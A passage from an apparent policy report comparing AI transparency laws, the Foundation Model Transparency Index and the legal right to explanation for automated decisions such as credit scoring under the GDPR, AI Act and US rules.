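| Law | In force | What people can see |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Reports on new frontier models; large developers' safety frameworks and risk summaries |
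| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits only from 1 January 2028 | Much the same, plus redacted audit reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mostly since 2 August 2026 | Notices and labels |
| Australia, privacy policy rule | From 10 December 2026 | Statements about automated decisions in privacy policies |

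The state laws apply to frontier models, meaning foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They mainly address catastrophic risk, which California defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A credit model that wrongly refused credit to ten thousand people would fall outside all three laws.

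In California, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must include the model's intended uses, any restrictions on its use and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

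However, the public can't see some of the information that California requires developers to report. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the law exempts these reports from public records requests. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. This information helps the state monitor developers, but outsiders can't use it to look for patterns.

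Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in early July. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares these two laws with California's and finds that New York and Illinois give developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Both states can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million. Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit.

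Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is mainly about telling people that they are dealing with AI. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. Deployers must label deepfakes and tell people when emotion recognition is being used on them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), generative systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule.

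Article 50 usually wouldn't help a loan applicant, because a credit-scoring system doesn't interact with her directly. Another part of the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring models, to tell people when they are subject to decisions the system makes or assists, but the EU has postponed that duty to 2 December 2027. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues expect this to improve disclosure in an area where they found some of the lowest scores.

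The Australian rule is closer to the loan applicant's situation. It covers organisations that use a computer program to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. They must state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions these are and what kinds of personal information the program uses. In September, the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator, published guidance titled *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). A refused applicant could learn from the policy that software was probably involved, but not how accurate it is.

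### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most detailed measurement of what AI companies publish. The first two editions appeared in October 2023 and May 2024. The third, by Wan and colleagues, appeared in December 2025 and is the latest as of 2026.

The Index consists of 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern the resources that went into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy. Thirty concern the model and its release, including tests of its capabilities and risks. The other 36 concern what happens after release, including who uses the model, what the company forbids, how often it enforces its rules and whether it discloses misuse. One indicator covers disclosure of the five largest sources of licensed training data, and another covers disclosure of the five largest government contracts.

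The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports answering every indicator. The researchers compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two team members independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

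A company earns a point for disclosing information, not for behaving well. A company that reveals poor pay for its data workers earns the same point as one that reveals good pay. A company also gets credit if it says it lacks the information but names the firm that has it.

| Company | 2025 score | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
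| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | 14 | New |
| xAI | 14 | New |

IBM earned all 34 points for the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The top three companies sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build products with it. The researchers disclose that their Stanford centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, which they say did not affect the scoring.

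Companies were most willing to publish information that helps sell a model. Twelve of the 13 released capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from the model having already seen the questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* similarly found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

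The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but much of the fall came from a change in which companies were scored. The scores of the nine companies included in both years fell by only five or six points on average, to 49. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall average by more than eight points. The rest of the fall, about three points, occurred because the five companies that left the Index had scored above average in 2024.

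Mistral accounts for about four of the five or six points that the returning companies lost. It had replaced an open flagship model, whose parameters anyone could download, with a closed one, and had stopped writing its own report. The other eight companies fell by only one or two points on average, because large gains at IBM and Writer offset most of the losses elsewhere.

The indicators changed as well. Nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones. They made some stricter. A company could once earn a point for a capability description as vague as "text generation", and now has to list the capabilities it trained for. They relaxed others, for example by asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Wan and colleagues do not estimate the net effect, so the size of the real decline among the returning companies is uncertain.

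Some of the decline was real, because companies withdrew information even on indicators that had not changed. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but later stopped. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider in its answers. Meta still named the type of chip it used but not how many. The scores therefore support the claim that several important companies became more secretive, but not that the industry became 17 points less transparent.

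The Index also provides some evidence that comparison encourages disclosure. In 2024, when the researchers first asked companies to write their own reports, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But companies that write reports score about twice as high as those that don't, so a score partly measures willingness to participate.

### Secrecy, gaming and security

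Companies most often defend non-disclosure as a way to protect trade secrets. Anthropic gave this reason for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued more specifically that competitors could combine the figure for a model's computing power with details of its architecture and training data to work out how Google built it.

Supporters of disclosure reply that some companies publish such figures and remain in business. IBM, for example, put the cost of its Granite model at $10 million and broke the sum down by stage. But Granite is a small model and IBM probably has less to lose from revealing how it was made, which weakens the comparison. A better reply is that much of the information the public needs would be of little use to a competitor. A bank can publish its refusal rates and the number of complaints it receives without revealing its formula. Companies may also have other reasons for secrecy.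 Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data.

California's law allows developers to redact trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret. Readers then at least know that something is missing. Developers must also keep the full version for five years, so a court or an investigator could later ask to see it.

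The gaming objection is that people will exploit whatever they learn. Suppose a bank's model favours applicants with a landline telephone because they have tended to repay. If the bank publishes this, anyone can have a line installed without becoming a safer borrower, and the landline stops predicting repayment. But if the bank publishes that missed payments count against applicants, some people will pay on time more often, which is what the bank wants. The risk is greatest for signals that are easy to fake and for systems whose targets are trying to avoid detection. A tax authority that published the exact pattern that triggers an investigation, for example, would help evaders avoid one.

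The risk of gaming is a good reason to withhold particular features and thresholds, but not everything. Knowing a bank's refusal rate, for example, doesn't help an applicant manipulate it. Providers may have the best opportunity to game disclosures, because they can train models to do well on published tests or write reports that satisfy the scorers without being informative. Stricter indicators make this harder, and disclosing the overlap between training data and tests would too.

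Publishing some details could also create security risks. Google warns that details of its data collection could help attackers plant harmful material where the company will gather it. A full description of a company's defences could also help thieves. Even so, eight of the 13 companies in the Index described how they protect their models from theft, including Google and Anthropic, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. A general description seems safe enough to publish, and companies can give regulators the details confidentially.

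### Who reads the documents

Even safe and accurate documents may go unread. Few loan applicants will open a privacy policy, let alone a system card. Pamuk's objections to disclosure go further than low readership. Supporters can accept that most people won't read the documents, because the case for publication depends on a few skilled readers acting for everyone else. A journalist who compares refusal rates can help thousands of applicants who never see the figures.

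AI may also make it easier to find information that companies have scattered across many documents. For the six companies that did not write their own reports, Wan and colleagues gave an AI agent the same search task as their human team. On average, the agent found information the team missed on 13 indicators per company, and the team found information the agent missed on eight. The agent did best on policies and usage information, which tend to be spread over many pages. Experts still had to check its findings, because some looked relevant but were not.

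Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that companies should decide who a report is for before deciding what to put in it. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include the organisation. They borrow the idea of materiality from financial reporting, where information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main users. One document is unlikely to serve all readers. Benchmark scores, for example, may be material to researchers and business customers but probably mean little to investors, who need to know a company's main risks and which executives are responsible for them.

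This would probably make reports more useful to the audiences that companies have in mind. But if a company could publish only for an audience it chose, it might write for investors and leave out the refusal rates that would interest a journalist or a tenants' group. Legal requirements can prevent this by setting a minimum that every organisation must publish in a standard form, whatever its audience. They also need enforcement, which was weak under New York City's law on automated hiring tools.

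## The case for explaining each decision to the person affected

The case for decision-level explanation begins with what the affected person needs to know. Published figures can show that a bank refuses too many applicants in one district, but an applicant can't learn from them whether her own refusal was based on a mistake. She has to live with the decision, and she is the person most likely to notice that a missed payment on her file belongs to someone else.

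### Planning and self-defence

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the fullest version of the moral argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She starts from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest, try and execute Josef K. without telling him the charge. He can't obey rules he doesn't know or answer an accusation nobody has stated. Her first real-world example is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify weak teachers. The city used its scores in deciding whom to fire, and those who were fired could find nobody to explain why.

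These people lacked what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. It includes having a say in the rules, planning ahead to meet them, and getting mistakes and unfairness corrected afterwards. Planning depends on correction. For example, saving for three years to qualify for a loan makes sense only if the bank will apply its rules as stated and correct its errors.

Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. An important interest justifies such a limit only if the interest is widespread and under threat, the limit protects it better than the alternatives would, and nobody could reasonably reject the burdens the limit imposes. She applies the argument only to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private ones such as lenders. It does not require a host to explain why someone was left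 off a guest list.

One alternative to explaining a decision is to provide evidence of wrongdoing, which is often easier. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on the score alone. But Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position would not have recognised the score as grounds for a complaint. Similarly, a job applicant rejected over her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treats it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign, unless the employer has to state why the score counts.

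Vredenburgh therefore wants decision-makers to tell people the relevant rule, the main reasons for it, and what generally brings about the result the rule rewards. A lender, for example, would explain what makes borrowers more likely to repay, which may differ from the change in an application that would raise the score fastest. She adds that such advice discourages gaming.

The hardest part of Vredenburgh's argument concerns the resources that useful explanations require. A simple explanation may omit what the person needs, a detailed one may be usable only by an expert, and tailoring explanations to each person would take a great deal of data and staff time. She proposes a high-level description of the rules, together with free experts who help people apply it to their own cases. She compares these experts to welfare caseworkers. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people who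 received a notice of "failure to cooperate" no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing.

A general description can be enough to expose an individual error. An Australian system averaged people's yearly income across the year to find those who had claimed too much in benefits. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits in the other half, when she earned nothing, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their debt notices were wrong without learning how the system had processed their files.

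Vredenburgh's argument therefore supports less individual detail than "a right to explanation" suggests. A bank could publish much of what she asks for on its website. But she allows for more personal explanations where more is at stake, as in a society where poorer people need credit to pay for education. She would also rule out opaque systems for high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute entitlements without giving people a chance to learn how to meet the rules.

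Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases there is no such right, because explanations are usually superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure what their supporters want. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. However, nobody knows in advance which decisions contain errors. If only the affected person can recognise a mistake, everyone has to be able to ask for an explanation, even though most will find nothing wrong. Karlan and Kugelberg's case is stronger for errors that an auditor could find by checking a sample of files.

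Cordasco and Véliz (2026) object specifically to self-advocacy as the basis of the right to an explanation. An explanation helps people defend themselves only if it is true and they can check it. But in some decisions, the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria along the way, and insisting on reliable, checkable explanations would make the decisions worse. This problem seems serious when a theatre chooses its director, but less so when a bank applies a fixed scorecard. Cordasco and Véliz accept that people are sometimes owed a full explanation, but on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

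### Respect, due process and human decision-makers

The argument from respect does not depend on whether the applicant can use the explanation. Suppose she has a terminal illness and will never apply for another loan. She could still reasonably object if a bank turned her down and declined to say why, because it would be treating her as a file to process even though she can understand reasons and respond to them.

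Due process also requires that people know the case against them and have a chance to respond. Vredenburgh notes that one justification for requiring reasons in English administrative law is that they let a person know whether she has grounds for an appeal. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, likewise base rights to explanation in court on the value of being able to contest a decision. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues more broadly that any use of governing power must be widely knowable and open to challenge. Publishing information about a system would partly meet Lazar's demand, but a defendant also needs to know what the court held against her in particular.

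All three arguments face the objection that people often can't explain their own decisions either. A loan officer may sincerely say that she refused an applicant because of his debts when she actually refused him because she disliked his manner. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) reviews evidence of such problems and concludes that critics hold automated systems to an unrealistically high standard. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide (reported by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

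The objection does little to weaken Vredenburgh's argument, because she makes the same demand of human bureaucracies. She asks for the rules and the reasons for them, which an organisation can give without knowing what an official was thinking. The due process argument withstands the objection for a similar reason. A judge's written reasons may omit a private prejudice, but an appeal court can still check whether they fit the evidence and the law. American courts have accepted a secret, unexplained risk score from COMPAS on this basis, where there was a separate rationale for the decision, as Górski (2026) recounts in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*.

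The argument from respect is more open to objection. If respect requires a complete and true account of what caused a decision, people regularly fail to show it. Taylor's *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023) raises the corresponding problem for automated systems, from which it is difficult or impossible to extract the explanations that people have moral reasons to want. A more modest version of the argument requires only that someone give reasons and stand by them.

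People can commit themselves to a reason by giving it, even when they misjudge their own motives. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked volunteers to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly switched the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice, and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. In a follow-up, volunteers who saw the same pair again kept choosing the face they had defended. Giving a reason seems to have committed them to it. Software that explains a credit score doesn't change how the credit model scores the next applicant. The bank has to make the commitment, and it can change the model if the model's decisions don't match the reasons the bank gives.

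### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When a company may make such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". But the phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and guides interpretation but does not create rights by itself.

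Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the regulation contains no right to explanation, only a limited "right to be informed". In their credit-scoring example, the applicant could learn how the system worked in general but had no right to the reasons for her own result. Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), replied that Articles 13 to 15 create a right to explanation whether or not they use the phrase. They thought the right should be flexible, but that the information must at least enable people to exercise their other rights. An applicant who knows only what kinds of data the lender uses, for example, can hardly contest a decision.

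National courts did not settle the matter. According to Górski, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 that a company had to disclose only the overall weights its system used across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view.

It was also unclear who had made the decision when a credit bureau calculated a score and a bank acted on it. The bank could say that a person made the final choice, and the bureau could say that it had only supplied a number. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union largely resolved this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The bureau is then responsible for the score under Article 22.

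### The ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice settled the main question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused to give or extend a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the Court calls CK, because an automated assessment found her credit standing inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had carried out the assessment.

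CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The firm went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. It had told CK a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the firm had arrived at the score. The firm provided nothing further, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had met its obligation. CK then took the council to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

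That court appointed an expert to work out what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex; the mathematical formula; the value the firm assigned her on each factor; and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same calculation in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

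Checking mattered because the Vienna court had clear indications that the information CK had received was false. The firm had shown her a score that suggested very good credit standing, but the profile it had used rated her unable to afford €10 a month. Even a clear explanation of the first score would not have helped her understand why the phone company had turned her down.

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the decision-making mechanism works and the result it produced for them. The court reasoned that the purpose of the right is to let people express a view on a decision and contest it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Selbst and Powles had proposed a similar reading eight years earlier.

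The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula does not meet this standard because most people could not follow it, and a detailed description of every step does not meet it because it would be neither concise nor easy to understand. But a system's complexity does not excuse a firm from explaining it. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different personal data would have led to a different result, but it did not require one.

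The Court treated CK's two scores separately. If the firm had never shown her the profile it supplied to the phone company, she could get it through her right of access to her own data. The firm would also have to explain why that profile differed from the score it had given her, because the difference was part of the logic involved. Since the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", a firm does not comply by clearly explaining a calculation that it did not use.

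Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A firm that considers some of the information a trade secret, or thinks it would reveal other people's personal data, must instead give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The drawback is that someone like CK may have to rely on an official to check material that she never sees.

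The judgment did not end CK's case, because the national court still has to resolve the dispute, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Going to court is also a slow way to get an explanation. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favor and the judgment on what it required.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right still depends on the decision being solely automated. If a recruiter reads a software ranking, looks at a few of the applications and rejects the rest, the employer can argue that a person decided. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers such cases. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes many systems used in hiring, education and public services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it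 harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

The job applicant could learn something from this that an explanation of her ranking would leave out, such as whether the recruiter ever looked beyond the top fifty names. In *The Right to Explanation*, Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) find both structural weaknesses and innovative potential in the article.

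One practical problem with Article 86 is its timing. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed parts of it, did not postpone Article 86. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. An applicant could argue that she already has the right, because Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and the list exists. An employer could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The employer's reading leaves Article 86 with almost no effect for sixteen months, which is odd if the legislators meant to leave it in force. The applicant's reading is also odd, because deployers would have to explain systems before the Act's main duties for those systems began.

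Credit applicants may be unable to rely on Article 86 in any case, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski argues that this excludes credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to explain creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. The threshold is lower than in the GDPR, since the assessment only has to involve automated processing. Member states were due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

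### American notices

American credit law is simpler. A lender must give a refused applicant its principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them, whether or not the decision was solely automated. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must also disclose the credit score it used, so an American borrower in CK's position should have received the unfavourable score at the start. However, the reasons can be very brief.

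American employment law generally requires no such notice. Vredenburgh contrasts lenders, who owe reasons for every adverse decision, with employers, who have to justify their hiring practices once there is evidence of discrimination. For example, under a rule of thumb used by the federal employment regulator, hiring one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group raises suspicion. She defends the difference by arguing that a single credit decision usually matters more than a single job application.

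State lawmakers have tried to extend individual explanations beyond credit. Under the AI law that Colorado passed in 2024, a company that used a high-risk system in making an adverse decision about someone's job, housing or insurance, for example, would have had to state its principal reasons. It would also have had to say how far the system contributed to the decision and what data the system used. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, before it had taken effect, to allow time for changes. California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decisions the same year and gave businesses already using such systems until 1 January 2027 to comply. The main differences between these duties concern which decisions they cover:

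| Rule | Decisions covered | What the person can learn |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of listed high-risk systems, even if a person decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments involving automated processing | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
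| US Regulation B | Adverse credit decisions, with or without software | The principal reasons |
| California privacy rules | Significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement | The system's logic, its output and how the business used it |

The California rules would do little for most people refused loans, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law. They are more useful to job applicants and tenants, who have no equivalent of the credit notice.

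### Technical explanation and legal justification

Even a lender that complies with all of these rules might explain a decision without justifying it. If Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that she would have passed at a different address, she would probably still have wanted to know why her address should matter to a €10 phone bill.

Górski bases a general criticism on this gap, arguing that the usual methods of explainable AI, including LIME and SHAP, are mainly useful to developers who want to improve a model, and that a consumer can do little with the weights these methods produce. He cites studies in which lawyers were unsure what to make of such explanations, some of which were passages of text with the most influential words highlighted. These studies are suggestive evidence about borrowers at best, since the participants were lawyers and the systems classified text.

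Górski proposes "justifiable AI" instead. We expect a judge to justify a ruling by setting out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, not by describing the firing of her neurons or how her mind wandered during the hearing. A Polish court cannot justify a judgment merely by reporting that an expert witness reached the same conclusion, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify a decision merely by citing a credit bureau's score. He points to European guidelines under which a company should explain what categories of data it used and why they are pertinent, how it built any profile and why that profile is relevant, and how it used the profile in the decision.

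This would give the applicant something to argue with. She could accept that the bank had calculated her score correctly and still dispute that postcode is relevant. It would also fit the argument from respect, since the bank would be giving its own reasons and would have to defend them.

A justification can be persuasive without being true. A bank could refuse someone credit because of her postcode and then tell her the reason was her income. Górski's comparison with judges is weaker here, because a judge who cannot find good reasons for a ruling is supposed to change it, whereas a bank that processes thousands of applications may write its reasons after the system has decided. The accuracy requirement in American credit law guards against this, and the Court of Justice's words "actually applied" provide a similar safeguard in Europe. Górski wants justification to supplement technical explanation,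 and it is of little use if the technical explanation is wrong.

Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* presents a stricter view, that explanations generated after the fact are too unreliable for identifying or overturning unfair decisions. On this view, the right to explanation is workable only with interpretable models. The Court, however, left firms free to use complex models, provided they can explain in plain terms what those models did with a person's data.

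## The case for combining the two

One view is that organisations should provide both kinds of information, because each fills a gap in the other. The argument has four steps:

1. An explanation of one decision cannot show whether the rule behind it is sound or whom else it affects. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, describe an employer that hires 50 per cent of male applicants and 20 per cent of female applicants. The women's rate is only 40 per cent of the men's, but a rejected woman could not learn this from an explanation of her own rejection.
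2. Information about the system cannot show whether an organisation applied its rule correctly to one person.
3. Many individual explanations, read together, can reveal the rule that a system actually follows, which may differ from the one its owner describes.
4. Published error rates tell a person how much an explanation of her own decision is worth.

People who want to know whether a system is sound and whether it treated them correctly need both system-level transparency and decision-level explanation, and can use each to check the other.

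### Comparing letters

Suppose the bank with the three-factor scoring formula keeps the formula secret but tells each refused applicant what balance would have got her the loan. Three applicants compare their letters:

| Income | Missed payments | Balance needed for approval |
|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | 2 | $6,000 |
| $50,000 | 0 | $2,000 |
| $40,000 | 1 | $5,000 |

If the score is a weighted sum, all three would have exactly the pass mark at these balances. Let a be the weight on income (in $10,000s), b the weight on the balance (in $1,000s) and c the deduction for each missed payment. Then:

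4.5a + 6b − 2c = 5a + 2b = 4a + 5b − c

The weights must therefore be in the ratio 4 : 3 : 5, which matches the bank's real weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose a fourth applicant, with an income of $50,000 and no missed payments, receives a letter saying she needed a balance of $4,000. The other letters imply that $2,000 should have been enough. Either the bank made a mistake or it used a factor it hadn't mentioned, and she could not have discovered this from her own letter.

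Applicants would need far more letters to reconstruct a complex model's rule, and they could only approximate it. If the letters were unfaithful, the applicants would reconstruct a rule that the bank doesn't use.

Error rates, in turn, can help someone who has received an explanation decide whether to ask for a human review. Kirat and colleagues reproduce an example with artificial data in which a model trained to minimise its average error is right for 97 per cent of the majority group and 58 per cent of the minority. Two applicants could receive equally clear and accurate explanations from this model, but the one from the minority would have much more reason to ask for a review. Training the model to do as well as possible for the worst-served group changes the figures to 83 and 82 per cent. The figures and explanations don't settle which model the bank should use, and Pamuk would want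 the bank to defend its choice in public.

### Individual rights and systemic oversight

The best-known legal version of the argument is in *Binary Governance* (2019), by the American law professor Margot Kaminski. The paper identifies three concerns behind calls to regulate algorithmic decisions. Instrumental concerns are about preventing bad results such as error and bias. Dignitary concerns are about respect for people as individuals with choices of their own. Justificatory concerns are about whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate.

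Audits and technical standards can address the instrumental concerns because they deal with the whole system. Kaminski argues that only individual rights can fully address the other two. Her article, excerpted on Wikibase Personal data's *Binary Governance* page, gives the example of a driver speeding to a hospital. A person hearing the driver's case can take the emergency into account even if nobody designed the rules for it. Even if an audit showed that a speed camera was accurate to within one mile an hour, the driver would still need a chance to explain.

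Kaminski also thinks systemic oversight needs individual rights. The GDPR relies heavily on what she calls collaborative governance, in which companies work out with regulators how to meet broad legal goals. She warns that this arrangement will fail without scrutiny from the public and the people affected, and the GDPR mostly leaves them out. For example, companies must assess the impact of risky data processing in advance, but these assessments largely stay inside the company or go to the regulator. Individual rights therefore also have to provide the missing scrutiny. Campaigners and journalists can collect the answers individuals receive and piece together how the system works, as the loan applicants did with their letters. Kaminski expects this to be slow and expensive.

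This part of her argument depends on how little the GDPR makes public. If the law required the bank to publish its formula and refusal rates, nobody would have to reconstruct them from letters, though the letters could still show whether the bank was telling the truth. Campaigners also need legal support to use individual rights this way. *Harnessing the collective potential of GDPR access rights* argues that the authorities neither acknowledge nor properly enforce the collective use of these rights. It reports that a separate submission to the European Commission's review of the GDPR listed many real examples.

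Kaminski and Malgieri (2019), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, propose using the impact assessment to connect information about the system with explanations of individual decisions. A company that has to examine its system anyway could use that work to produce "multi-layered explanations" instead of explaining individual decisions separately. This would save effort and might make the explanations more consistent. But the company would write both the assessment and the explanations, so an error in the assessment could reappear in every explanation.

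### From transparency to trustworthiness

The European Commission's expert group on AI connected the two kinds of information in its 2019 guidelines, which listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including transparency and accountability. Schmude and colleagues link these requirements. In their account, trustworthiness depends partly on transparency, which organisations achieve partly by explaining decisions to the people affected. The explanations give people the information they need to contest a decision, and redress mechanisms let them have it corrected.

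The link between explanation and redress is the weakest. An organisation can disclose and explain by producing documents, but redress requires someone with the power to change the decision to reconsider it. Schmude and colleagues note that much current AI does not let people question a decision interactively or update the decision in response to what they say, and that governance processes are often closed to public challenge. A welfare claimant could receive a full explanation of why an algorithm flagged her for fraud and still have nobody to send her evidence to.

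Redress alone also doesn't make a system reliable. If a bank reverses 300 wrongful refusals without changing its model, it will probably make the same mistakes next month. The chain needs a further step, in which the organisation learns from the decisions it reversed.

### Statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts most of this chain into law for online platforms. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, for example, it must give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means. It must also send a version without personal data to a public database. Platforms publish transparency reports with overall figures, and those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must do so twice a year. A user who disagrees with a decision can appeal to the platform and then take the dispute to an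 independent body outside the courts.

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* is by far the largest system of AI-related explanations. In September 2026 its counter showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, or about 245 a second. Platforms marked 43 per cent of the decisions as fully automated. These totals are a poor guide to social media because a few marketplaces dominate them. According to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*, a site that reorganises the official data, Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

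The most frequent ground in the database is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", from which a user learns almost nothing. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reviews earlier studies that found platforms mostly cited their terms of service without naming the provision. It also covers the 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025. Pinterest classed the content in all its statements as "other", and Facebook and Instagram did so in more than three-quarters of theirs.

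That was also the first period for which platforms had to write their transparency reports in a standard format, so Trujillo and colleagues could compare the reports with the database by computer. The table shows how many actions each platform took on its own initiative to enforce its terms, and the two columns should match.

| Platform | Database (millions) | Transparency report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
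| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
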